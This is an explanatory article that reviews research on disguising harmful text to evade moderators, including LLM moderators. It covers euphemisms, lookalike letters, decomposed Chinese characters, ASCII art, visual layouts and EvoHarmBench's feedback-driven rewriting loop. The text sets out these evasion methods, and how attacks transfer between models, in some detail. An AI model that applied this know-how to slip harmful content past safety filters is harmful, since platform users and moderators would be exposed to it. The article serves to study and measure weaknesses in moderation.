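A euphemism that gets past moderators is of little use to a TikTok creator if viewers don't understand it. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, began calling the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos. He told the BBC that much of the audience won't know whom he means. Dash finds that most people born in the 20th century don't recognize "unalive". A creator quoted in the South African Press Council's *The other side of content moderation* expects that posts will soon "feel like a riddle to anyone reading".

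In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) describe a measurable trade-off between evading detection and being understood. They use a theory of conversation that distinguishes addressees from bystanders, who only overhear. In algospeak, the bystander is a machine. The more a writer alters a message, the less likely the machine is to detect its meaning, but the fewer addressees understand it. The Majority Understandable Modulation (MUM) is the point beyond which most of the audience can no longer follow most of the message.

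They model understanding as an S-shaped logistic curve:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − b)))

Here d is the amount of alteration and U is the share of readers who understand. The value a sets how steeply the curve falls, and b is the amount of alteration at which half of readers understand. With invented values of b = 3 altered words and a = 1.5, 82% of readers understand a message with two altered words, 50% understand one with three, and 18% understand one with four. Readers who share more background knowledge have a higher b.

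A second curve gives D, the probability that the moderator flags the message. The evader wants to maximize U × (1 − D), the share of readers who understand the message multiplied by its chance of getting through. Suppose 80% of readers understand a light disguise, but the moderator flags it 70% of the time. The product is 0.24. If only half of readers understand a heavier disguise, but the moderator flags it 20% of the time, the product rises to 0.40. An evader can therefore do better with a disguise that fewer readers understand.

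To estimate the curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, all of which GPT-4o correctly identified. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher then made five versions of each sentence, with about 10% of the words disguised in the first and about 50% in the last, starting with the most important words. Repeating this for each of the seven classes from Fillies and Paschke produced 700 texts.

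Seven general-purpose models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-VL-32B and two small models from Meta and Mistral. For detection, each model judged every text three times and the majority verdict counted. For understanding, it had to reconstruct the altered words, and the answer counted if it was at least 95% similar to the original. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the results for each model and type of disguise, and noted the level at which it crossed one half. The medians of those crossing points are:

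| Disguise | Detection drops below half | Reconstruction drops below half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | Level 2.2 | Level 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | Level 4.3 | Level 0.8 |
| Emojis | Level 3.8 | Level 1.5 |
| Respelling as another real word | Level 4.0 | Level 4.6 |

The crossing points are approximate because several of the reconstruction curves fit poorly and the paper gives two values for GPT-4o mini's detection of code words, 2.7 and 3.7, though the median is 2.2 with either. The overall trend is clearer. Detection fell steadily as the disguise got heavier in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and disguise type, and reconstruction did so in 33. Replacing letters with symbols or digits did little to prevent detection, and six of the seven models still caught most of these texts at the heaviest level.

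An evader needs to alter a message enough that the moderator no longer understands it but readers still do. But when code words, paraphrases and emojis were used, every model stopped recovering the original words well before it stopped flagging the text. One reason may be that all 20 original sentences were misinformation, so a model that flagged any strange sentence about masks would have scored well without understanding it. Fillies and colleagues suggest that models can flag unusual patterns without recovering the meaning. Not every missed text is a mistake, because once unrelated words have replaced enough of the important ones, the sentence no longer makes the false claim to anyone who doesn't know the code.

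The more serious problem is that the experiment included no human readers. The reconstruction curve shows only how language models handled code words that a researcher chose for the test, and a correct synonym might have failed the 95% requirement. People who have seen "unalive" hundreds of times already know what it means and don't need to reconstruct it. Fillies and colleagues say that experiments with people are still necessary. For now, the claim that people stop understanding words as the disguise gets heavier rests on experiences like Pearlman's and on common sense, which is probably enough to accept the direction of the effect but not to say where the threshold lies.

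If the claim is right, a moderator that evaders sometimes beat can still benefit a platform, because evaders have to write less clearly to beat it. Fillies and colleagues see an advantage in pushing abusive users from loose paraphrase toward more formal codes, which take effort to teach. But people giving advice about safer drug use face the same pressure, and *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* warns that masking can distort their information or keep its intended audience from finding it.

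### Codes that only a small group needs to read

The trade-off restrains people who want a large audience. It restrains a closed group much less, because its members only need to understand one another and can learn a code that outsiders don't understand. Fillies and colleagues allow for this by making the threshold depend on shared knowledge, and they assume that their evaders want maximum reach. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their definition, but a platform can't count on the need to be understood to hold back a closed group.

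For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They asked Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, to define words that specialists had identified as the forums' in-group language. Given little more than the word, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. With the same help, it defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly, perhaps because Stormfront's members rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is harder to guess from use.

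Every time a group uses its code, it produces an example that a platform can learn from if it can read the messages. But the platform first has to notice which words are codes. On that task, the best model reached an F1 score of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Examples can also be misleading. For one ordinary word that doubles as a hateful meme, all ten example posts happened to use the literal meaning.

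Groups that want to recruit face the same trade-off. The commenters who explained far-right codes under the Daily Mail video made the codes understandable to newcomers, but also to any moderator who read the thread.

### How much context helps

The gain from surrounding messages is smaller when a moderator gets only a short stretch of conversation. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, started with 1.28 million messages from Discord servers related to cybercrime and picked 100 that looked hard to interpret. Three graduate students explained each message by itself, then with the 20 messages before it and the 20 after it, and finally with the channel's full history, web searches and a language model. The researchers gave two OpenAI models the first two versions of the task. Other students counted how many of the 100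 explanations matched an agreed interpretation:

| Reader | Message alone | With 40 nearby messages | With full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 41 | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 58 | Not tested |

The students were outsiders, and their results show how little an outsider may understand of a conversation that its participants follow easily. The comparison with the models is less reliable, because the students worked in Japanese on messages from English-language chats. They had also written the agreed interpretations after consulting a language model, which could have biased those interpretations toward the models' readings. The larger model's improvement from 37 to 58 is better evidence, because only the context changed.

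The larger model could sometimes decode respelled words when it had enough context. It did worse when a coded phrase also made sense literally, and then fluently explained the wrong meaning. Abbreviations were also difficult. When one user asked how much "djs" was left, the model interpreted the question as being about discounts, but "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store. Another message mentioned "rw", and neither the channel's history nor the web searches established what that meant.

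Half of the nearby messages came after the one in question. A person reviewing a complaint can read those later messages, but a filter that decides before publication can't. On TikTok, the decisive context may be in the video rather than the text. Viewers understood the "music festival" videos because they could see a crowd of protesters, which a filter that reads only captions would miss.

Even good context doesn't make up for outdated knowledge. Daniel Klug, one of the researchers who interviewed TikTok creators about algospeak, told the Press Council that platforms soon learn a respelling and that users then switch to new codes, images or gestures. An interviewer for Scientific American observed that online words now come and go within days or weeks. Firoozfar and colleagues also tested two conventional classifiers on posts found with search terms that weren't used to collect the training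 examples. Both classified about 68% of the posts correctly, compared with the 55% they would have got right by labeling every post uncoded.

The operator of an LLM moderator can add a new term and some example posts to the prompt, but someone has to spot the term first and remove it once the trend has passed. If "music festival" is still listed as a code for a protest after people stop using it that way, the moderator will mostly flag posts about actual music festivals.

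## Text that people recognize by sight and models misread

Some disguises depend only on how text looks, so readers don't have to learn or guess a meaning as they do when they first see "unalive". The lowercase Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" look identical in most fonts, but a computer stores them as the numbers 97 and 1072. If someone types "hacker" with the Cyrillic letter, readers don't notice, but a model receives different tokens and has to infer which word the writer meant.

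Models can also lose the layout of a text. When one word is directly above another on a screen, people see that they belong together. The model receives the lines one after another, so the two words may be dozens of characters apart. Color and bold type often don't reach the model.

### Chinese characters taken apart

Many Chinese characters are made of parts that are also characters. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). If someone writes the parts separately, as 力口, a Chinese reader can still recognize 加, although the text now contains two different characters. The Japanese letters カ and ロ look almost the same as those parts and can replace them.

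In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods, which they call decomposition and cross-script substitution. They kept an altered form only if they could still recognize the original character. Two people then saw 572 of these forms without context and named the right character in 99.1% of their answers. This shows that the individual characters were readable, but the test did not measure how easily people read whole messages written this way.

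The benchmark contains 980 Chinese texts from three existing collections of offensive and harmless writing. The researchers marked the words in each text that mattered most to the verdict, then altered only those words, only the words around them, or both. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled the original and altered versions as hostile (attacks on a social group), abusive (other attacks), benign, or too dependent on context to decide.

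Across 176,916 comparisons, models missed 6.1 percentage points more of the harmful texts when characters were altered, and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the other texts. When a model had labeled the original correctly, it also labeled the altered version correctly 75.7% of the time. This figure was 81.6% when only the text around the decisive words changed, 77.3% when only the decisive words changed, and 68.3% when both did. The errors therefore came partly from odd writing elsewhere in the text, not just from failing to recognize an insult.

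Overall accuracy fell by much less, from about 50% to 45%, because some of the changed labels were corrections. The altered characters turned a right label wrong in roughly 12% of comparisons and a wrong label right in about 7%. Accuracy was low to begin with partly because the labels were difficult, and the human annotators often disagreed on them before settling on a final version.

The models differed widely. On a smaller, more balanced set of 157 texts, when cross-script substitution altered both parts of each text, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 92% of its correct labels, GPT-5.5 kept 67% and GPT-5.4 mini kept 48%. Decomposition was easier for all three, which kept 98%, 83% and 71% of their correct labels, respectively.

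In 200 comparisons between the two methods, annotators preferred cross-script substitution 148 times and decomposition 20 times. The trade-off that limits euphemisms may therefore not apply here, because people preferred the disguise that models handled worse as text.

### Reading, recovering and judging

Wang and colleagues asked each model for a literal copy of the text, the writer's intended message, a short interpretation and a label. This let them look for the first step that went wrong. Suppose the text contains 力口. A model that copies it as 刀口 ("knife edge") has misread the characters. If it copies them correctly but interprets them as "strength" and "mouth", it has missed the intended meaning. If it recovers the whole sentence but chooses the wrong label, it has misjudged the content.

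With the researchers' main settings, 25% of answers failed at reading, 12% at recovery and 33% at judgment, while 30% passed all three steps. When the researchers varied how closely a copy had to match, reading failures ranged from 17% to 34% and judgment failures from 27% to 39%.

Judgment looks like the biggest problem, but the models also mislabeled about half of the original texts, so many of these failures probably had little to do with the altered characters. A correct label is also weak evidence that the model understood the text. About 45% of the altered texts received the right label, but only 30% of answers passed all three steps, so about 15% had the right label despite a bad copy or a misunderstood message.

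### When the layout carries the message

Much larger drops occurred when researchers changed the appearance of a whole passage. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, hid harmful phrases of at most ten words in friendly customer reviews and used visual cues to make them stand out to people. They tested thirteen moderation systems, among them guard models, general-purpose LLMs and commercial services. For ten of these they report detection separately for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults. The ranges below show the lowest and highest of the five categories for seven systems:

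| Moderator | Original phrases detected | Detected after visual rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 75–98% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 45–75% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 78–97% | 0–3% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Google's Perspective API | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |

These results are for a single attempt per text. When an attacker could see the verdict and try up to three versions, detection fell below 1%.

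In an online study with 250 participants, 92% recognized the harmful content in the format behind these figures. The average over all 21 formats was 80%, after the researchers had checked what participants said they saw. In control surveys with only harmless texts, participants reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so they weren't just guessing. Because they knew they were looking for harmful language, people scrolling through reviews would probably miss more.

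An experiment with images gives a rough idea of how much a warning helps people spot hidden text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, hid words in pictures, for example by arranging objects into letters. Four people who knew about the hidden words found at least 95% of them. Another 114 people, who didn't know, recognized the posts as harmful between 64% and 89% of the time, depending on the type of picture and whether they used a phone or a computer. The gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the warning, because the two groups did different tasks and each person in the larger group saw only six posts. Even the lower figures for people are far above the detection rates in the table.

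Eyesight explains only part of the failure, despite the title of Yang and colleagues' paper. When they mixed harmful words into harmless text without visual cues, about 70% of the results got past Perspective. Adding visual cues raised this to 99%. Most of the evasion therefore came from separating and diluting the harmful words, much as Roblox players do when they split a message over several lines. The visual cues mainly help people put the phrase back together. Formatting can't change a model's output unless some trace of it reaches the model, so Perspective presumably received formatting codes, altered characters or something similar.

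The study shows that these systems can fail badly, but it doesn't measure how often they do on real platforms. The researchers constructed the texts using harmful phrases from a research dataset. The general-purpose models were older or smaller than the best ones in SinoGlyphBench, and nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would do as badly on the same texts. For services that return a score, such as Azure and Perspective, the study used a fixed threshold of 0.5, but a platform might choose another.

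### Ordinary misspellings work less well

The same thirteen systems were much harder to evade with ordinary changes to characters and words. Yang and colleagues made these changes automatically with three standard tools. Of the resulting texts, 5–8% got past Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 8–10% got past GPT-4o. The rate was 22–23% for Llama Guard 3, about 33% for Azure and 62–63% for ShieldGemma 2B, a smaller version of the ShieldGemma model in the table.

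Even these figures may overstate how well misspellings work, because they count every harmful text that a moderator passed, including those it would have passed anyway. ShieldGemma 9B missed 38% of the misspelled phrases, but it also missed between 25% and 55% of the original ones, depending on the category, so the misspellings may have had no effect on it. ShieldGemma 2B's result could likewise reflect a weak moderator more than effective misspellings. Judging an attack requires comparing its success rate with the rate at which the moderator misses unaltered texts.

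Results for character swaps also vary between studies. In *Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024), GPT-4o missed 41% of texts with swapped characters, about four times the rate in the newer comparison. OpenAI's o1-preview missed 28%, and three of the ten models missed all of them. The two studies used different phrases and substitutions, so neither GPT-4o figure measures how well the model handles altered characters in general.

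### Letters drawn with letters

That study used character swaps as a baseline for its main subject, ASCII art, which uses typed characters to draw pictures or large letters. *ASCIIBench* (2025) describes its characters as "visual primitives rather than semantic tokens". To recognize a large H, a reader has to see two vertical strokes. If the drawing is 60 characters wide, each character in a stroke is 61 positions away from the one below it in the model's input, counting the line break. The model would have to work out which characters line up before it could detect a stroke.

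Berezin and colleagues wrote 26 toxic phrases in 269 styles of ASCII lettering that people can read easily. All ten language models and three dedicated moderation tools they tested missed every phrase. The models often guessed that the drawing spelled "hello", which suggests that they recognized ASCII lettering but could not read it.

A platform could use a model's ability to detect ASCII art to send all of it to human reviewers, though this would delay harmless drawings. GPT-4o detected ordinary ASCII lettering every time, but it detected only 16% of one specially designed type and none of another. Retraining a Llama 3.1 model on ordinary ASCII lettering reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 18% for that lettering, but the rate was still 96% for the two special types. The retrained models also handled new lettering styles better than new phrases, because they had learned to recognize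 certain phrases in many styles more than to read ASCII art.

### Showing the model a picture

A platform could convert a message into an image and give it to a vision model, so that the model processes the text as it appears to readers. Li and colleagues found that most of the vision models they tested could read black text on a white background almost perfectly.

For altered Chinese characters, however, the benefit of using images instead of text depended on the disguise. With cross-script substitution, models kept 81% of their correct labels when given images and 76% when given text. With decomposition, they kept 78% with images and 84% with text. The text averages cover twelve models, while the image averages cover only the ten that accept images, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models. An image preserves the resemblance between a Japanese letter and part of a Chinese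 character, but when a character is decomposed, the model still has to combine the separated parts and can misread them first. Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped in all four cases, but only by 1 to 1.5 points.

Images of ASCII art are harder for models to read. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art* (Hua and West, 2026) tested eight vision models on 20 English and 20 Chinese words drawn in eight ways. Average detection ranged from 45% for the easiest kind of drawing to 6% for the hardest. Shrinking the image often helped, because the small characters blurred together and left only the large shape. But the best size varied between models, and some models did poorly at every size. A platform that shrinks images would also have to check the full-size versions, or it would miss harmful small text inside a harmless large word.

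Hua and West measured detection indirectly. They asked the model whether the mood of the image was positive, negative or neutral, and counted a harmful word as detected if the model answered "negative". They therefore counted a word as missed even when the model read it but considered the image neutral.

Users can also put harmful text in images. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected and generated 1,700 images containing harmful text that was hard for models to detect but that at least two of three annotators could read. GPT-5 classified 98.6% of the images as safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 84.5% as safe. GPT-5 managed to copy out the harmful text for only 22% of the images, and Gemini for 37%.

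The researchers also distinguished failures to read the text from failures to recognize it as harmful. In one group of 300 images, the text was fairly legible but harmless surroundings obscured its purpose. Gemini transcribed the harmful text in 64% of these images but passed 84% of them, so better text recognition alone wouldn't have fixed those errors. However, the main results don't show how often the models would have flagged the same words in plain print, so some apparent failures may be disagreements about what is harmful.

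Two attempts to improve the models also made them wrongly flag more harmless images. Detailed instructions to examine each image step by step reduced the attack success rate for the largest Qwen3-VL model from 90% to 83%, but raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 4.2%. Retraining a smaller model reduced its attack success rate from 95% to 13.5%, but raised its false positive rate from 1.6% to 8.2%.

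After retraining, the model could copy out the harmful text in only 35% of cases, up from 25%. It had apparently learned what disguised images tend to look like but still could not read most of them. Such a filter could penalize people for unusual lettering. Wang and colleagues warn against this in Chinese text too, where mixed scripts, dialect spellings and creative typography are often harmless.

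### Cleaning the text or lowering the threshold

Normalizing text takes less computation than using a model to inspect an image. But standard Unicode normalization, which converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, leaves a Cyrillic letter in "hacker" unchanged because Unicode defines it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. The filter needs a separate table of lookalikes to convert such letters.

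*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes such a table for a system that detects AI-written text. The table was an effective defense when applied to incoming text, but applying it to the training examples as well was a mistake because it removed the altered text the model could have learned from. The same is probably true of moderation, though the study didn't test that.

A lookalike table can also damage legitimate text. If it converts every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one, it will garble Russian messages. Similarly, a rule that always joins the Chinese characters 力 and 口 would sometimes join them when the writer meant to keep them apart.

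Normalization doesn't restore a message that depends on layout. Removing color and bold type only from the copy that the model reads can make the problem worse, because readers still see cues that the model doesn't. A platform could remove the same formatting from the published post, but then people couldn't use it for emphasis. This would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues could still create texts whose harmful content about 80% of people recognized after the platform had removed formatting such as color.

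Lowering the threshold has the more direct drawback of flagging harmless text. In tests of different thresholds for Azure and Perspective, even the best setting helped only a little. Settings low enough to catch more of the altered texts made the systems much less accurate on an equal mix of harmful and harmless texts. The hidden phrases were in friendly reviews, so a threshold low enough to catch them also caught ordinary reviews.

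Yang and colleagues conclude that the ability to recognize these visual transformations has to be built into the moderation model, and that adding examples to a prompt isn't enough. Retraining can help older classifiers, which a platform can run and modify itself. A platform that rents its moderator from a vendor usually has to wait for the vendor to make such changes.

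## Chinese platforms: rewriting a message until the moderator passes it

Most of the tests described so far gave moderators a fixed set of disguised texts, but real users can revise a blocked message and try again, as the Roblox players did. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark by a team at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, imitated this process with messages from Chinese platforms. Leading language models missed 38% of the messages without rewriting. After twelve rounds of rewriting, about 80% got past the same models with their harmful meaning still recognizable.

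### Homophones in fixed tests

Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a user can replace a character with another that sounds the same or similar. People also do this for fun. The Chinese word for 8 is *ba*, so "88" means "bye-bye" in chats, and someone who doesn't understand a joke may write 李姐 ("Miss Li") instead of 理解 ("understand"). Homophones don't have to look like the original, unlike the altered character shapes that Wang and colleagues tested. A reader can sound them out, but a model must have learned how the characters are pronounced.

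Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 comments with such replacements, half of them offensive, from RedNote, a Chinese social network. The best of seven models, OpenAI's o3-mini, caught 54% of the offensive comments, and 88% of the comments it flagged were offensive. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless comments but missed 141 of the offensive ones. When told to reason step by step, it missed 157, and in one example it explained at length why the literal meaning was harmless. Adding a transcription in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters, reduced the misses to 125, with 9 harmless comments wrongly flagged.

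Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, altered about 2,500 toxic sentences in eight ways. With Chinese instructions, homophones were the hardest alteration for eight of nine models to detect. GPT-4o caught 81% of the original sentences and 49% of the versions with homophones. With English instructions, it caught 77% of the originals and 21% of the homophone versions, so an operator may be able to improve a moderator by translating its instructions into Chinese.

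These models are now old, but newer ones also do poorly on fixed tests. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 missed between 47% and 62% of the toxic texts in five Chinese datasets. Tencent's and Baidu's commercial moderation services missed between 64% and 90%, although they may apply narrower rules than the people who labeled the datasets.

A fixed test can therefore reveal serious weaknesses, but it can't measure how well a moderator holds up against someone who learns from its decisions. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that language model defenses with strong benchmark results have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

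### How EvoHarmBench works

The benchmark starts from 5,002 real messages from e-commerce, social media and local-service platforms, all of which escaped moderation until a user reported them. A language model first selected messages that looked deliberately disguised. Professional moderators then recorded each message's type of violation, plain meaning and method of disguise. Two people labeled each message, and a third checked the result. The messages fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

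The researchers grouped messages with similar intent and disguise into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 messages. Each cluster has one rewriting strategy, a set of written instructions for altering any message in it. The benchmark therefore tests whether a technique works repeatedly.

Suppose that a cluster contains 20 ways of calling another player a hacker on the games forum. In each round:

1. A language model rewrites all 20 messages according to the current strategy.
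2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model scores how well each rewrite preserves the original meaning.
4. Another model reads the results and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it improves the cluster's score.

Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for every task except moderation, partly because it was less cautious about harmful content than the leading models.

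A rewrite counts as a success only if the moderator passes it and its harmful intent remains recognizable. The comparison model rates recognizability from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1, and a success needs at least 0.5, or a rating of 3. If 16 of the 20 rewrites pass but only 14 of those score at least 0.5, the attack success rate is 70%. Without this threshold, a rewriter could succeed by replacing an accusation with something harmless.

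### Results after twelve rounds

For comparison, the researchers also gave the seven leading models the original messages without rewriting them:

| Moderator | Original messages missed | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
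| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Three small models, each tested with and without extra training on moderation data, averaged 91.2%.

In some clusters, the moderators would have scored perfectly on a fixed test of the original messages, yet most rewrites got past them. The leading models caught every original in one cluster that promoted gambling platforms and in another that directed people to social media contacts. After twelve rounds, 86% and 94% of the rewrites in these clusters, respectively, succeeded.

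The success rate also varied by category, averaging 92% for pornography, 90% for gambling and fraud, and 63% for abuse. The rate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 47% for abuse to 98% for gambling and fraud, so its overall rate of 73% is a poor predictor of how it would do on a platform that mainly deals with one of these problems.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because it compares messages rewritten with feedback to originals that weren't rewritten. Even a single rewrite without feedback would probably have raised the miss rate. But success rates climbed quickly in the early rounds and then leveled off, so feedback did contribute, and a user could get most of the benefit in fewer than twelve rounds.

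The moderators' instructions may also have helped the rewriter. To avoid blocking harmless posts, the models were instructed to pass a message when the evidence was insufficient. Jian and colleagues argue that this leniency alone can't explain the increase, because the instructions were the same with and without rewriting. But leniency could still account for part of it, since a rewriter only has to create doubt under such a rule. Stricter instructions would probably reduce the success rate and block more harmless messages. EvoHarmBench can't measure how many harmless messages a moderator blocks, because it contains only harmful ones, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

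### Why repeated tries matter

A moderator can do well on a fixed test and still fail against a persistent user. Suppose, as a toy example, that it misses 10% of disguised messages. If a user tries twelve versions of a message, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that the moderator blocks all twelve is 0.9¹², or about 28%. The user therefore has about a 72% chance of getting at least one version through.

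Real attempts aren't independent. If a moderator always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text twelve times is no better than sending it once. But a user who learns from each rejection can do better than 72%. If the chance of passing rose by five percentage points with every attempt, from 10% to 65%, the chance that at least one of the twelve passes would be 99.8%.

In EvoHarmBench, each new strategy is based on the results of earlier ones. If the moderator blocked several rewrites for the same reason, the next strategy can avoid the feature that got them blocked. If the comparison model could no longer recognize the original meaning, the next strategy can disguise the message less.

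The benchmark's success rate is also stricter than the one in the toy example. It is the share of messages that succeed under the strategy the benchmark finally keeps for the whole cluster, so a message doesn't count as a success just because one of its twelve versions got through. If every strategy had the same 10% chance with each message, this share would stay fairly close to 10% however many rounds the process ran.

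Luck may have inflated the results. The average cluster has 22 messages, so two extra successes raise its success rate by nine percentage points. Because the process keeps any strategy that improves the score, it will sometimes keep one that was only lucky. This is hard to rule out because the researchers scored the strategies on the same messages they used to develop them. They repeated the process three times on 20 clusters with small models and got similar averages, but repeating it wouldn't reveal a bias that affects every run equally.

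### Would this work on a real platform?

The main doubt is whether people on a platform can understand the rewrite, since they don't have the original message beside it, as the comparison model does. The passing mark of 3 is also generous. For a hidden contact address, it means that a reader needs a lot of reasoning to recover the address.

The researchers asked people to check 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. People recognized the harmful intent in 84% of those the comparison model had accepted as readable, but also in 77% of those it had rejected, so the model's score was a weak predictor of whether people would recognize the intent. Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound because the model wrongly rejected 128 rewrites and wrongly accepted only 44.

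This doesn't follow, because the sample deliberately included about as many low-scoring rewrites as high-scoring ones, whereas accepted rewrites are far more common in the full results. If the percentages from the human check apply to the seven leading models, the true average would be at least 67%, which is 84% of the published 80.3%. It would reach about 83% only if every remaining rewrite had also passed moderation, so the published average is near the top of the range. Even 67% would be much higher than the miss rate for the original messages. But the human checkers were judging whether a meaning they already knew had survived, so the check doesn't show how many strangers would understand the rewrites.

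The success rate also depends heavily on the rewriter. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with Qwen3-32B in all the other roles reduced the rate from 73% to 40%. Gemini had already missed 37% of the original messages, so twelve rounds with Qwen added only about three percentage points. With GPT-5.5 in those roles, the rate was 12%, mainly because it refused, added warnings or wrote harmless text. The new models also took over the readability scoring, so stricter scoring may explain part of these drops. The 80% result therefore applies only to the particular moderators and attacker tested. A person might do better than these models, since *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) argues that evasions written by a language model reflect its training and are less inventive than those of real users.

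All 5,002 messages had already escaped a platform's moderation, so neither the 80% nor the 38% for unaltered messages shows how often ordinary violations get through.

A real user would also face obstacles that the benchmark leaves out. Twelve rounds with a cluster of 22 messages require 264 submissions, and a platform could limit how often the user posts or suspend the account long before the end. Platforms don't usually give a detailed reason for each rejection, whereas the benchmark passes the moderator's written reasons to the model that revises the strategy.

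However, an attacker could refine a strategy on a model that they rent or run themselves, where no platform counts the failures, and post only the finished messages. The researchers took 1,000 finished rewrites from each of the tests on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and gave them unchanged to the other two models. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the original target. The same models had missed the original messages at rates 14 to 21 points lower. About half of the rewrites would still fail on a new model, so account penalties would still help somewhat, but they wouldn't prevent the practice.

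OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since this test. These may be better at recovering hidden meanings, but attackers can also use better models to write the disguises.

### Training on known evasions

An obvious response is to train the moderator on more examples. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) their three small models on 5,000 real messages from a moderation platform. Half were harmful and covered the same five categories as the benchmark. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against Qwen3-4B, but rose slightly against Qwen3-8B, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 90.6% to 92.5%.

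This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, because the models were trained on ordinary moderation data rather than on messages selected for their disguises. They were also trained to answer only yes or no, while the benchmark required a reason and a verdict.

Training directly on evasions can have a much larger effect, but part of the gain may come from the model flagging more text of every kind. Yang, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10 to 40 disguised examples. Its detection rate for texts with split characters, pinyin initials or emojis rose from between 51% and 73% to at least 95% for each kind. But it also flagged more than 30% of harmless texts, up from 2.7%.

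Putting ten examples of each disguise in the prompt raised detection to between 87% and 92%, and the model wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless texts. It still misunderstood between 30% and 73% of the disguised texts that people checked, depending on the type of disguise.

To produce training examples automatically, Kang and colleagues trained a model to write indirect insults that another model would let through, then disguised some of the characters. The indirect wording raised the average miss rate of seven moderators from 60% to 68%, and the disguised characters added only about one more point. A detector trained on these examples averaged 92.0% accuracy on five fixed test sets, compared with 90.8% for one trained on a mixture of existing datasets. The gain is small, and the fixed tests don't show whether it would hold up against further rewriting.

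Another Alibaba project compared fixed and adaptive tests directly. The Yuvion Team (2026), in *Yuvion LLM*, trained models on disguised messages as well as ordinary moderation data. Its adaptive test multiplies the share of rewrites that pass by a score for how well they preserve the original meaning, so the figures aren't comparable with EvoHarmBench's. These are the results for the smaller of its two main models and GPT-5.4:

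| Category | Yuvion-8B, fixed test (higher is better) | GPT-5.4, fixed test | Yuvion-8B, adaptive test (lower is better) | GPT-5.4, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 94.3 | 88.9 | 13.9 | 7.0 |
| Gambling and fraud | 95.3 | 90.5 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| Abuse | 93.8 | 90.8 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Pornography | 88.9 | 87.7 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Spam | 41.9 | 68.0 | 23.5 | 24.5 |

In all five categories, the model that did better on the fixed test did worse on the adaptive one. A platform that chose its moderator based on the fixed test could pick the one that is easier to evade. But the scoring may explain part of this reversal. The fixed test uses the F1 score, which penalizes false positives, while the adaptive test contains only harmful messages and so favors a model that flags more messages.

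The training did help. The larger Yuvion-32B scored 20.6 on the adaptive test, compared with 27.7 for the model it derives from and 22.3 for GPT-5.4. But Yuvion's makers also designed the test, and the training data covered similar kinds of disguise.

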